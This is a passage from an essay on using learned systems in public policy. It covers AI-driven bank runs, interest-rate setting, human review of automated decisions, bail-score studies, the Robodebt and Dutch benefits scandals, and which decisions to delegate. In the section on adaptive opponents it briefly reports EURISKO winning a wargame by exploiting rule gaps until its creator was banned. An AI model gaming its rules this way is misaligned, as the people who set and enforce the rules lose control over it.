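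The conclusion is a little too strong. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) themselves cite research in which AI predicted crises more accurately, though they doubt this would extend to an unprecedented crisis. Human supervisors lack the same data, and most of them failed to foresee the 2008 crisis. The argument is therefore a good reason not to expect AI to prevent crises, but a weaker reason to prefer people. People may have an advantage once a crisis has begun, because ministers, regulators and bankers can share knowledge they never wrote down and invent new solutions. Sweden did so in 1992, when it separated its failing banks' bad loans from their sound business.

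### Opponents who adapt

Banks change their behavior in response to regulation. Suppose a rule limits how much a bank may borrow relative to its capital. Danielsson and Uthemann expect banks to use AI to find contracts, perhaps derivatives, that carry the same risk as borrowing but that the rule treats more leniently. The supervisor's figures would then make the bank look safer than it is. Something like this happened without AI before 2008, when failing banks reported capital levels that didn't indicate trouble.

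This also weakens the claim that AI suits the supervision of single firms. The claim still holds for ordinary mistakes and familiar kinds of fraud. But a bank searching for gaps in the rules will try to look like a well-behaved one, and it needs to find only one gap that the supervisor hasn't covered.

Danielsson and Uthemann compare this with EURISKO, a program that beat every human competitor at a naval wargame in the 1980s. One of its tactics was to sink its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre faster. The organisers changed the rules after each victory, but it won again. Eventually they told its creator, Douglas Lenat, that he and his program were no longer welcome. A financial regulator can also change the rules each time banks find a way around them, but it can't exclude all the banks from the financial system.

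Financial firms respond to one another as well as to the regulator, and this is how a shock becomes a crisis. In the model that Danielsson and Uthemann use, each investor either stays or runs, meaning that it sells its assets or withdraws its money. The system can survive if only a certain share of investors get out, and this share, θ, measures its resilience. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis, while running pays nothing. Human investors who try to run succeed only with probability p, because they are slow, and AI investors always succeed. If AI systems make up a share μ of the investors, a run occurs whenever resilience is below

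θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

(This θ has nothing to do with the model parameters in performative prediction.)

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. If all investors are human, the threshold is 0.3, so a financial system with a resilience of 0.35 survives. If half are AI systems, the threshold rises to 0.4 and the same financial system collapses, even though the underlying economy has not changed. Fast investors take more money out, which gives everyone else more reason to leave early.

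Better private information makes the outcome in this model more extreme, so that almost everyone stays or almost everyone runs, but it does not raise the threshold. The extra danger comes from speed and from AI systems that rely on the same public data and so tend to act together. Danielsson and Uthemann point to the American stock market crash of 1987, in which trading programs sold because prices were falling, which drove prices down further. The model can't show how large the effect would be today, because nobody has measured p or μ for a real crisis.

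If this is right, AI investors will usually absorb small shocks and occasionally turn a large one into a very fast crisis. The ordinary data would look calmer than before. A learned system trained on those data might rate the financial system as safer just as it was becoming more fragile, and officials who looked only at their usual indicators could make the same mistake.

### Interest rates

Interest rate decisions suit machine learning less well than fraud checks but better than financial crises. The goal is clearer than in a crisis, and central banks have decades of data on inflation and employment. But a bank that meets eight times a year makes only 160 decisions in twenty years, and because it makes them in response to the economy, their effects are hard to separate from the conditions that prompted them. The Lucas critique also applies in full, because much of the effect of a rate change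 depends on what people think the bank will do next.

AI can speed up policy analysis. Danielsson (2025) reports in *AI and financial stability* that the Bank of Canada estimated a 25 per cent American tariff on Canadian goods would reduce Canada's GDP by 6 per cent, while the Chinese language model DeepSeek took 12 seconds to build its own model and estimated 4 per cent, with a range of 1 to 8. A committee could use such a tool to try out dozens of assumptions in an afternoon. But the comparison does not show whether either estimate is accurate, because neither is checked against what happened. Both estimates also depend on how firms and governments would respond to a tariff unlike any in recent data.

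Reinforcement learning could go further and search for a decision rule, such as how far to raise interest rates for each combination of inflation and unemployment. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compared these methods with dynamic programming, an older technique that works out the best decision rule from a fully specified model. In his simulations, dynamic programming generally did as well or better when it could compute an answer. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the model is too large for dynamic programming, as it may be when an economy contains many kinds of household. But Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor decision rule without any sign of a problem, and that its successes depend on accurate simulators.

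That last condition is the hardest for a central bank to meet. A chess program can practise in a perfect simulation of the game, but a central bank has no such simulation of the economy. The bank could still run a learned decision rule alongside the committee for several years and compare their choices. That would show where the two disagree, but not what would have happened if the bank had followed the rule.

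### How far better methods help

Economists began answering Lucas soon after he published. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* took two existing American models, one of them developed partly by the Federal Reserve, and simulated policies on the assumption that people's expectations would respond rationally. Economists later moved towards smaller models that spell out what people believe and how they decide. Simulations with learning agents continue this work. In the Phillips curve example, even a crude simulated union that expects last year's inflation to continue would show that the fall in unemployment is temporary. The simulation would be a less reliable guide to how long the fall lasts, because real unions may catch on faster or slower than the simulated one.

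Karten and colleagues go further with the LLM Economist, the simulation in which language models play workers and a tax planner. They say that letting the workers vote for a new planner mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can change along with the economy. Voting might help a society correct a bad tax, but the claim has the same weakness as the AI Economist's, because real taxpayers may not respond as the simulated ones do.

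Experiments provide better evidence because they record real responses. Danielsson and Uthemann accept, following the economist Christopher Sims, that a statistical model can predict the effects of a policy if its training data contain similar changes in policy. They expect modern AI to do much better than the models Lucas criticised, because governments have changed taxes, benefits and interest rates many times. But AI can't be trusted to predict the effects of changes unlike any in its data. A system trained on a hundred small rises in interest rates may predict the effects of the next one well and still predict poorly what would happen if the central bank abandoned its inflation target.

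Even a well-run trial can mislead if people know that it is a trial. A family that receives an extra £200 a month for one year may save it, while a family that expects it for life may move house or have another child. Businesses may not bother to learn how to manipulate a loan score that covers one small town, but they will hire consultants to help once it covers the country.

Frequent updating helps if the system's effect on people is mild, as in the policing example with k at 0.5, but it can do harm if officials update before people have finished responding. Karten and colleagues tested this by varying how long their planner kept each tax schedule. When it changed taxes every 8 steps, it reached 62.3 per cent of the best achievable welfare, compared with 90 per cent when it waited 128 steps. The workers needed about 120 steps to adjust, and waiting longer than 128 brought no further gain.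 A real tax change can affect people's choice of career, so a government that retrained its tax system every year would be learning mostly from people who were still adjusting.

These methods should therefore work best for repeated decisions with quick feedback and mistakes that do little harm, such as choosing which tax returns to audit. An agency could audit some returns at random every year to find out what cheats had learned to hide from the model. A central bank can't do the same for banking crises, because it can't start a crisis as an experiment, and a bank run might be over before the central bank could retrain a system on data from the first hour.

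Danielsson and Uthemann instead propose deciding the response in advance. A central bank could promise to lend automatically, against good collateral, whenever certain market prices fell by a set amount. Investors' AI systems would then have less reason to run, because the central bank's help would be assured. They also suggest a direct link through which the central bank's AI could query private banks' AIs about how they would react to a shock, without seeing the banks' confidential data.

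Both ideas run into the problem they are meant to solve. An investor who knows the exact trigger can take more risk just short of it, or try to push prices past it, and a bank's AI has an incentive to give the regulator a reassuring answer. Danielsson and Uthemann recognise the danger with triggers and want strict conditions on the lending. They still prefer automatic lending to a committee that has to approve each step, because they expect a crisis to be over in minutes or hours instead of the days or weeks it used to take.

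## Human review of automated decisions

In human review, an official checks a system's output and can overturn it, as when a committee has to approve each emergency loan. Few government decisions are as urgent as a bank run, so most leave time for review. Keeping "a human in the loop" has become the usual answer to worries about automated decisions, but it improves accuracy only if the official is right often enough when she disagrees with the system.

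### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. An official reviews every claim and catches 40 per cent of the errors, which leaves 60. She also wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 45. Her review has therefore raised the number of errors from 100 to 105.

In general, let e be the share of decisions the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Then

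errors after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w.

Review reduces the number of errors only if e × c is larger than (1 − e) × w, or equivalently if

c/w > (1 − e)/e.

When the system errs in 10 per cent of cases, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The official in the example is only eight times as likely. Her usefulness depends heavily on the quality of the system:

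| System's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she catches | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 35 | 215 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

The same human reviewer can substantially improve an inaccurate system but triple the errors of a very accurate one. An agency that buys a more accurate system and keeps the same reviewers may therefore lose much of the added accuracy it paid for.

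Whether human review is worthwhile depends on how harmful the errors are as well as how many there are. If a reviewer corrects 40 errors that are each twice as harmful as the ones she adds, her review reduces total harm as long as she adds fewer than 80, even if the number of errors rises. As with any other objective, someone has to choose how much weight to give each kind of error.

An agency can also choose which cases to review. Suppose the system refuses 200 of the 1,000 claims, and 60 of its 100 errors are among those refusals. If the same official reviews only the refusals, she catches 24 errors and adds 7, so the total falls from 100 to 83. She does a fifth of the work of reviewing every claim and gets a better result, because the system is wrong more often among the refusals.

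### Experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On the measures the experimenters used, people with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

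When people were better than the AI, combining the two improved on people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answer 69 per cent. When the task was to identify birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people who saw the AI's answer 90 per cent. To improve on the AI in either task, people had to be at least 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. They did so with birds but not with hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are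 also good at knowing when to distrust the AI.

This is awkward for governments, which have the most reason to automate a decision when the system is better at it than their staff. Two popular remedies, showing people an explanation of the AI's answer and showing them the AI's confidence level, also made no significant difference in the pooled results.

The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. When they created something, such as a text or an image, people and systems together did slightly better than either alone, though there were too few such experiments to rule out chance. A ministry might therefore gain more from having officials redraft a language model's letters than from having them approve its decisions.

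Most government review is a choice between fixed options, but it differs from these experiments in other ways. Many participants were students or people recruited online to classify pictures, and they had little reason to care about the outcome. A judge has training and experience, and a bad decision can embarrass her.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

American bail courts provide the best evidence on real officials. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and early 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report that scored the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and recommended whether to release the defendant. Judges could overrule the recommendation and often did.

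A judge may overrule a score only because she wants to release more people, which is not evidence of her skill or lack of it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest scores. To account for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, they used differences between strict and lenient judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues had in New York.

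On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges did no better than they would have by overruling it at random.

The better and weaker judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants whose files looked similar, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Experience made little difference, but the better judges were much less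 likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule on overrides will suit every official. A court could in principle let its best judges override the score freely and ask the others to follow it. It would need enough cases and recorded outcomes to tell the two groups apart, and it would have to explain to most of its judges that they were in the group asked to follow the score.

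*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested whether judges decide better when they see the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age and criminal record. Court staff calculated the score for every defendant but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit, which made the selection of cases effectively random.

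Randomisation solves part of the problem of missing outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, and both groups contain the same number of people who would behave well if released without bail. Judges without the score release 600 people, of whom 150 go on to commit a crime. Judges with the score release 620, of whom 160 do. The number of people released who behave well therefore rises from 450 to 460. On balance, the score has spared 10 people unnecessary bail and led to the release of 10 more who commit a crime, although nobody knows which of the people who had to post bail would have behaved well without it.

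*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found, in real data from 1,891 cases, that showing judges the score's recommendation did not significantly change the number of errors they made. Judges disagreed with the recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases when they hadn't seen it and about 25 per cent when they had. The paper also estimated that decisions based on the score alone would have required bail from many more people who didn't need it. The same was true of decisions by Llama 3, a language model given the same information about each defendant. These are interim results from about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and Llama 3 is an old model that was not given the police officer's account of the arrest or the lawyers' arguments.

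The Wisconsin result and the finding that most judges are worse than an algorithm come from different comparisons, so they do not necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only whether judges or the algorithm ranked defendants better by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the decisions themselves, and the score's recommendations were stricter than the judges' decisions. The score could have ranked defendants very well and still recommended bail for too many of them, which officials could fix by moving the cutoff. The judges, scores and hearings also differed between the two places.

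A second trial of the same score, in four Utah counties, showed the opposite pattern. Judges there made their first decision from papers alone, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the score. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases. Judges who hadn't seen the score demanded cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7 per cent of all cases, compared with 46.1 per cent for judges who had seen it. In both Utah and Wisconsin, seeing the score raised judges' agreement with its recommendation by about six percentage points, which made them more lenient in Utah. The worse one thinks unnecessary bail is, the stronger the case for showing Utah judges the score.

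Officials may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), the bank's article on the study, notes that this happened even though the algorithm's predictions had not changed. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges, who can point out that they followed official advice if a released defendant commits a crime.

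Public pressure seems to have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The election gave the judges more reason to be careful, but there is little sign that it improved their decisions.

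### Why reviewers stop looking

A court can measure how well its judges review a score today, but their review may get worse over time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises Nicolas Spatola's experiments on how people come to rely on AI. Systems that gave people direct answers made them more reliant over time than systems that helped them think a problem through. When a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

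The article gives no error rates, so it is hard to know how large the effect would be in a benefits office, but the mechanism is plausible. A caseworker who has checked 300 correct decisions in a row has learned that checking is usually a waste of time, and her manager may be counting how many files she closes. Spatola thinks such pressure matters as much as psychology. In the formula, c may fall after the agency has measured it, and it may fall fastest with a good system because the reviewer so rarely finds an error.

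Spatola also cites research from Stanford on why explanations often fail to help. People use an explanation to catch errors only if checking it is easier than doing the task themselves and they have some reason to bother. This is a particular problem with language models. Suppose a model reduces a 40-page file to one page. A caseworker can quickly check whether each statement in the summary appears in the file, but to find out what the summary left out, she has to read all 40 pages, which is the work the summary was meant to save her.

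*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a system that isn't good enough, and because the clerk who missed the error gets blamed when the system fails, instead of the managers who bought it.

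Green proposes instead that, before using a system, an agency show that it is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed form of human review works. A democratic body would then decide whether to approve it. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on the agency. The agency could test its reviewers on old cases whose correct answers it already knows, which would address an objection it might reasonably raise, that it can't test them on a system it isn't yet allowed to use.

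Human reviewers sometimes catch a system's errors. A county in Pennsylvania uses a learned system to score calls to its child-abuse hotline, and for a time a technical glitch showed the staff some wrong scores. Alexandra Chouldechova and her co-authors (2022) used the glitch to study how staff responded to the tool's errors. An earlier paper on the glitch, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff overrode the tool more often when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. Unlike many reviewers, the staff had information that the score didn't use. They had heard the caller's allegations, so they could notice when a score made no sense.

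### Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and Arkansas

Critics of automated government often cite three scandals together, as Ramos and Stojmenova Duh do in their attack on the Emirati plan. All three seriously harmed people who depended on the state, but only one involved a system that learned from data while in use.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule. From July 2016, a computer compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in the tax records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no further evidence, the scheme spread the annual income evenly over the year. If a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits, the scheme would treat her as having earned A$500 every fortnight, including those when she was unemployed, and demand some of her benefits back.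 To disprove the debt, she might need payslips from several years earlier.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 of the roughly 300,000 mismatches found each year. The new scheme could send out 20,000 notices a week because it didn't need an official to look into each one. Putting an official back might not have helped much. An official whose job was to check that each notice followed the rule would have approved nearly all of them, even though the rule itself was unlawful.

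Several people had the power or the knowledge to stop the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that the law didn't allow debts calculated by averaging. From 2017, a member of the appeals tribunal ruled against individual debts. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, so each ruling helped only the person who had complained. The ombudsman also investigated in 2017 and asked for clearer letters, more help with evidence and a reassessment of debts, but did not call for an end to averaging. An official inquiry later found that a head of the responsible department had misrepresented legal advice and delayed telling the minister about the problem.

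The money at stake helps to explain the silence. The government had expected to recover A$1.5 billion, and a Senate inquiry pointed out that the department collected more when people found it harder to prove their real income. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that the averaging was unlawful. It scrapped the scheme in May 2020 and promised to repay 470,000 debts. By then the department had spent A$606 million to recover A$785 million, most of which it had to refund.

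The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a model trained on past applications. From 2013, the tax authority used it to score new applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials had to look for problems in the files without any information about why the applications had scored highly.

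Other decisions by the authority did at least as much damage. Its fraud investigators treated whole groups of parents as suspects because they had used the same childminding agency. The authority also read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's benefit if they had missed a signature or failed to pay a small part of the fees. People made both of these choices, which would have ruined families even without a model. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh therefore attribute too much of the harm to the technology when they write that a self-learning system wrongly accused about 35,000 families.

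Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, warned her superiors in 2017 that the authority had wronged parents and should compensate them, but they did not act on her advice. Parents who went to court did little better, because the highest administrative court accepted the authority's harsh reading of the law until 2019. Some families lost their homes, and more than 2,000 children from affected families went into care. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

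Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state replaced their judgement with a formula. A nurse still visited and typed in the person's answers to a long list of questions, and software then put the person into a category with a set number of hours. Researchers had designed the categories using data on earlier patients, but the state applied them as a fixed rule. Some people with cerebral palsy or quadriplegia lost 20 to 50 per cent of their care.

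The visiting nurse could see that the result was absurd but no longer had the power to change it, and the officials who could change it didn't understand the formula well enough to notice the problem. During the court case, the patients' lawyers discovered that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. A state court stopped the formula in 2018 because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change. A fixed rule is in principle much easier to inspect than a neural network, but this helped the patients only after someone with the authority to demand answers inspected the formula.

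### What makes review work

A reviewer needs enough time to reach her own view. Suppose a system closes 4,000 benefit cases a week and a proper check takes 15 minutes. Checking every case would take 1,000 hours a week, or about 27 full-time officials. If the agency employs three, they have 100 seconds for each case, which is too little time to do more than approve the system's decision. They would do better to check about 440 cases properly. Most of these should be cases where the system is often wrong or an error would do serious harm, such as stopping a family's only income. The rest should be a random sample, so that officials can also find new kinds of error in cases that look safe.

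The reviewer also needs information that the system didn't use. The hotline staff had the caller's story, while the Dutch officials had a score with no reasons. A benefits officer who sees only the system's input data can catch a calculation error but can't discover that the data are wrong, so she may need to phone the claimant. For the most serious decisions, she could also write down her own answer before she sees the system's, so that it can't influence her. This takes longer and would be wasteful for a routine change of address.

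An official who reviews a system's decisions needs the power to overturn them, which the Arkansas nurses had lost, and she must not be penalized for using it. If an agency requires a written explanation when she disagrees with the system but not when she agrees, agreeing becomes less work. Requiring a short reason in both cases is fairer. Albright's findings suggest that the agency should also hold an official who follows bad advice as accountable as one who rejects good advice.

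Reviewers who can only correct individual cases can't fix a faulty rule. If 200 caseworkers each correct three strange debts a week, none of them may realise that there are 600. If they record their reasons, someone can add up the corrections, and that person needs the authority to suspend the whole system. Robodebt's managers received many such warnings from the tribunal and kept the system running, so it would be safer to give this authority to somebody whose budget doesn't depend on the debts.

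An agency can also use its records to identify good reviewers, provided it eventually learns which decisions were right. It often doesn't, because a family that wrongly loses a benefit may never appeal. The agency can instead test reviewers with planted errors. It takes old cases whose correct outcome it has carefully established, changes some of the decisions to wrong ones, and mixes all the cases into the reviewers' normal work. Airports do something similar when software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. The wrong decisions must never reach a real claimant, and they should resemble the system's real errors, because reviewers would too easily spot an obvious mistake such as a pension awarded to a six-year-old.

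The planted cases let the agency estimate both c and w. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of c is 40 per cent, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 27 to 54 per cent. With 200 planted errors, the range narrows to roughly 33 to 47 per cent. The test also needs to include correct decisions, because a reviewer who overturns everything would catch every error. Reviewers may catch fewer errors over time, so the agency should repeat the test every few months, in line with Spatola's recommendation to test people after long exposure to a system.

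## Which decisions human institutions should keep

An agency can test how many errors its reviewers catch and may still be using the system for a decision that no parliament meant to delegate. Sometimes nobody decides to delegate it. Tech Policy Press' *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* cites American cities where software keeps adjusting the traffic signals without waiting for an official's approval, and calls such systems a form of delegated authority. Most people would want a vote before software set their taxes, though few want a council vote on every traffic light. Economists and political scientists have spent decades studying which decisions should be delegated to human experts, and much of what they found applies to learned systems too.

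### Two tests for giving power to experts

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out principles in *Unelected Power* (2018) for putting a decision beyond the daily reach of elected politicians. Roughly, he would allow it only if:

- the legislature can state the goal clearly enough to check whether the agency has met it;
- the public's preferences about the goal are fairly stable;
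- politicians who kept the power would be tempted to break their own promises;
- experts are confident that the agency's instruments work;
- the agency won't have to make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses.

The condition about broken promises weakens the case for learned systems the most. Tucker argues that expertise alone is no reason to give up a decision, because experts can advise a minister in public and leave the decision with her. A government gives up the decision itself when it needs to make a commitment people will believe. If it controls interest rates, it will be tempted to cut them before an election, and because people know this, they don't fully believe its promise of low inflation. Handing the decision to people it can't easily dismiss makes the promise believable.

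The usual argument for a learned system is that it is more accurate than officials, which on Tucker's view qualifies it only to advise. Using software also doesn't by itself commit a government to a policy. A minister who can have the system retrained overnight still controls its decisions, unless a law prevents her from retraining it.

Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), started from people's motives. In their model, how well a task goes depends on talent, effort and luck. Politicians want to be re-elected, so they try to do better than voters expect. Bureaucrats want other professionals to think them talented. In a simplified version, suppose talent varies between people with variance s² and luck has variance n², both following a bell curve. One more unit of effort then raises

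- a bureaucrat's estimated talent by s² / (s² + n²);
- a politician's chance of re-election by 1 / √(2π(s² + n²)).

The model favours bureaucrats for technical tasks. When a job requires a rare skill, good results are strong evidence of ability, so a professional has a strong incentive to work hard. A politician in the same job will win or lose mostly on whether she has the skill, so effort helps her less. For example, if n² is 1 and s² rises from 0.25 to 4, the bureaucrat's reward for effort rises from 0.20 to 0.80, while the politician's falls from 0.36 to 0.18. The two rewards are in different units, so only the direction of each change matters.

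Alesina and Tabellini also favour bureaucrats where politicians would be short-sighted or where an interest group has a lot at stake. They favour politicians where the public may change its mind, or where a good policy means compensating the losers and coordinating several measures at once.

A learned system has no career to protect or election to win, so the argument's points about effort don't apply to it. The motives that matter are those of the people who buy, run and check it. But the argument's points about the task itself hold whoever does it.

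### Four decisions

The two tests give quite different answers for different decisions:

| Decision | The system may recommend | The system may decide | The system should not touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting interest rates | A rate, with forecasts under several assumptions | Nothing beyond routine data work | The inflation target, the weight on unemployment, the vote |
| Flagging benefit claims for inspection | Changes to the inspection rules | Which claims an official inspects, up to a fixed number | Stopping a payment, accusing a claimant, choosing which personal data to use |
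| Setting the income tax schedule | Estimates of revenue and of who gains and loses | Nothing | The rates, and how much an extra pound matters to rich and poor |
| Closing schools in an epidemic | Forecasts with schools open and with schools closed | When to alert ministers | The order to close or reopen |

Interest rates meet Tucker's conditions for delegating to an independent body about as well as anything does. The goal is a number, governments are known to be tempted to abandon it, and the instrument usually works. A rate rise hurts people with mortgages, but the committee isn't asked to choose between them and savers. These are reasons to give the decision to an independent committee, but they don't show that the committee should pass it on to software. The committee meets only eight times a year, so automation would save little. Much of a rate change's effect also depends on what people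 expect next, so someone has to explain the decision and make promises that Parliament can hold them to.

The committee could publish the system's recommendation alongside its own minutes. If the committee often departed from the recommendation and inflation often missed the target, members of Parliament could ask about specific departures. Publishing the recommendation before the meeting would be a mistake, because investors would trade on it and some committee members might follow it to avoid blame, as Albright thinks bail judges do.

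Flagging claims is the only one of the four decisions that a learned system could reasonably make. An agency does it thousands of times, the inspection shows whether the flag was right, and a mistake does little harm as long as the claimant is paid in the meantime. Tucker's argument for independence doesn't apply, since there is no promise to protect. Ministers should be able to change or stop the system at any time.

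The Dutch scandal shows that officials can treat a flag as an accusation. To avoid that, an agency could mix flagged files with randomly chosen ones and not tell inspectors which are which. Suppose it inspects 2,000 claims a month, 1,600 chosen by score and 400 at random. If inspectors find errors in 30 per cent of the scored claims and 5 per cent of the random ones, the score is helping them find errors. If the two rates converge, the agency should stop using the score. Ministers still have to decide how many honest claimants they are willing to subject to inspection, and Parliament should decide whether the system may use facts such as nationality.

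The tax schedule fails Tucker's last condition almost by definition, because its purpose is to settle who pays. Yet the economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997) that Congress could leave much of the design of taxes to independent experts and keep the basic choices, such as how progressive the system should be. The idea deserves more respect than it usually gets. The American tax code is full of favours to well-organised groups, and under Alesina and Tabellini's model bureaucrats are the better choice in such cases. But tax relief on mortgage interest, a technical detail to an economist, can determine whether some families keep their house, and those families would want a politician to blame if they lost it. Alesina and Tabellini also found that politicians prefer to keep redistribution for themselves whether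 or not that is best for the public, so they may never hand tax design to experts.

The decision to close schools fails nearly every condition. It involves weighing infections against lost lessons and parents' jobs, and the importance people give to each changes as an epidemic drags on. Evidence about what closure achieves is weakest at the start, when the decision is most urgent. A closure also requires paid leave for parents, meals for poor children and laptops for pupils without them, which a cabinet can arrange together but a system that forecasts infections can't.

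The argument for automating this decision is speed. Tucker wants the legislature to settle in advance what happens in an emergency, which would provide most of that speed. The law could require ministers to meet within a day whenever the system's forecast of hospital admissions passed a set level, and to publish their decision and reasons. It could also make any closure order lapse after three weeks unless they renewed it. Ministers might still decide badly, as several governments did in 2020, but they would have to look at the forecast first.

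### The dispute over legitimacy

The Norwegian political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra thinks a learned system could legitimately do far more than this. In *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he assumed that AI had become better than people at forming policy and asked whether political theory gave any reason to refuse its help. He considered the objections that people need politics to live a full life, that government is legitimate only if citizens take part, that machines have no morality, and that they can't be transparent or accountable. He concluded that none of these rules out an AI technocracy, provided that people keep control of society's direction and basic goals and have the means to intervene, and that citizens might even gain better ways to participate.

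In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the Irish legal philosopher John Danaher worried about rule by algorithms, which he called "algocracy". He argued that good results are not enough to make a public decision legitimate, because people must also be able to take part in it and understand it. The same objection applies to rule by a wise elite. Danaher considered ways to resist such systems or live with them, including human review and technology that helps people keep up, but doubted that any would be enough. On his account, a more accurate system can be a greater threat because rejecting it is harder to justify.

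Danaher's argument is strong for systems like the AI Economist, whose tax schedules even its designers couldn't intuitively explain. It is weaker for benefit inspections, because claimants have never known why an inspector chose one file over another, and most would probably care much more about why they lost money. Sætra assumes the systems are competent, which the evidence has not yet shown, and his argument depends on people being able to choose the goals while the system handles everything else.

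American lawyers have had a similar argument about whether government agencies can use machine learning. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr examined the main legal obstacles. When Congress gives an agency power, it must also provide an "intelligible principle" to guide how the agency uses that power. A machine learning system needs an exact objective, so in one respect its instructions are clearer than most officials'. To decide what procedure the government must follow before taking something away from a person, courts weigh what the person could lose, the risk of error and the cost of a better procedure. An accurate system may do well on this test. Coglianese and Lehr concluded that agencies can use machine learning within existing law if they do so responsibly.

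The usual justification for giving agencies so much power is that their staff are experts who can respond to new circumstances. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that an agency gives up those qualities, and so weakens its own claim to decide, when it buys software its staff don't understand. In Arkansas, for example, officials couldn't explain why the state's formula had cut a disabled person's care. Calo and Citron still want agencies to adopt tools that add to their expertise.

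Coglianese and Lehr disagree with Calo and Citron less than it seems. Coglianese and Lehr describe what the law allows when an agency behaves responsibly, while Calo and Citron mostly describe agencies that did not. An agency could meet both standards if its own staff could explain a decision and change the system without the supplier's help. Many agencies would fail that test today, and it would rule out some of the language models that ministries are buying.

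### Can ends and means be kept apart?

Tucker and Sætra rely on the idea that politicians choose the ends and experts choose the means. In *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*, the political scientists König and Wenzelburger (2020) defend applying this idea to algorithms. They argue that a system can't learn which goals a society should have, because there are no correct answers to train it on. Developers can check a credit model's forecasts against actual defaults, but no record shows what the right abortion law would have been. Democratic politics is also partly a way of finding out what people want, and citizens must be free to change their minds.

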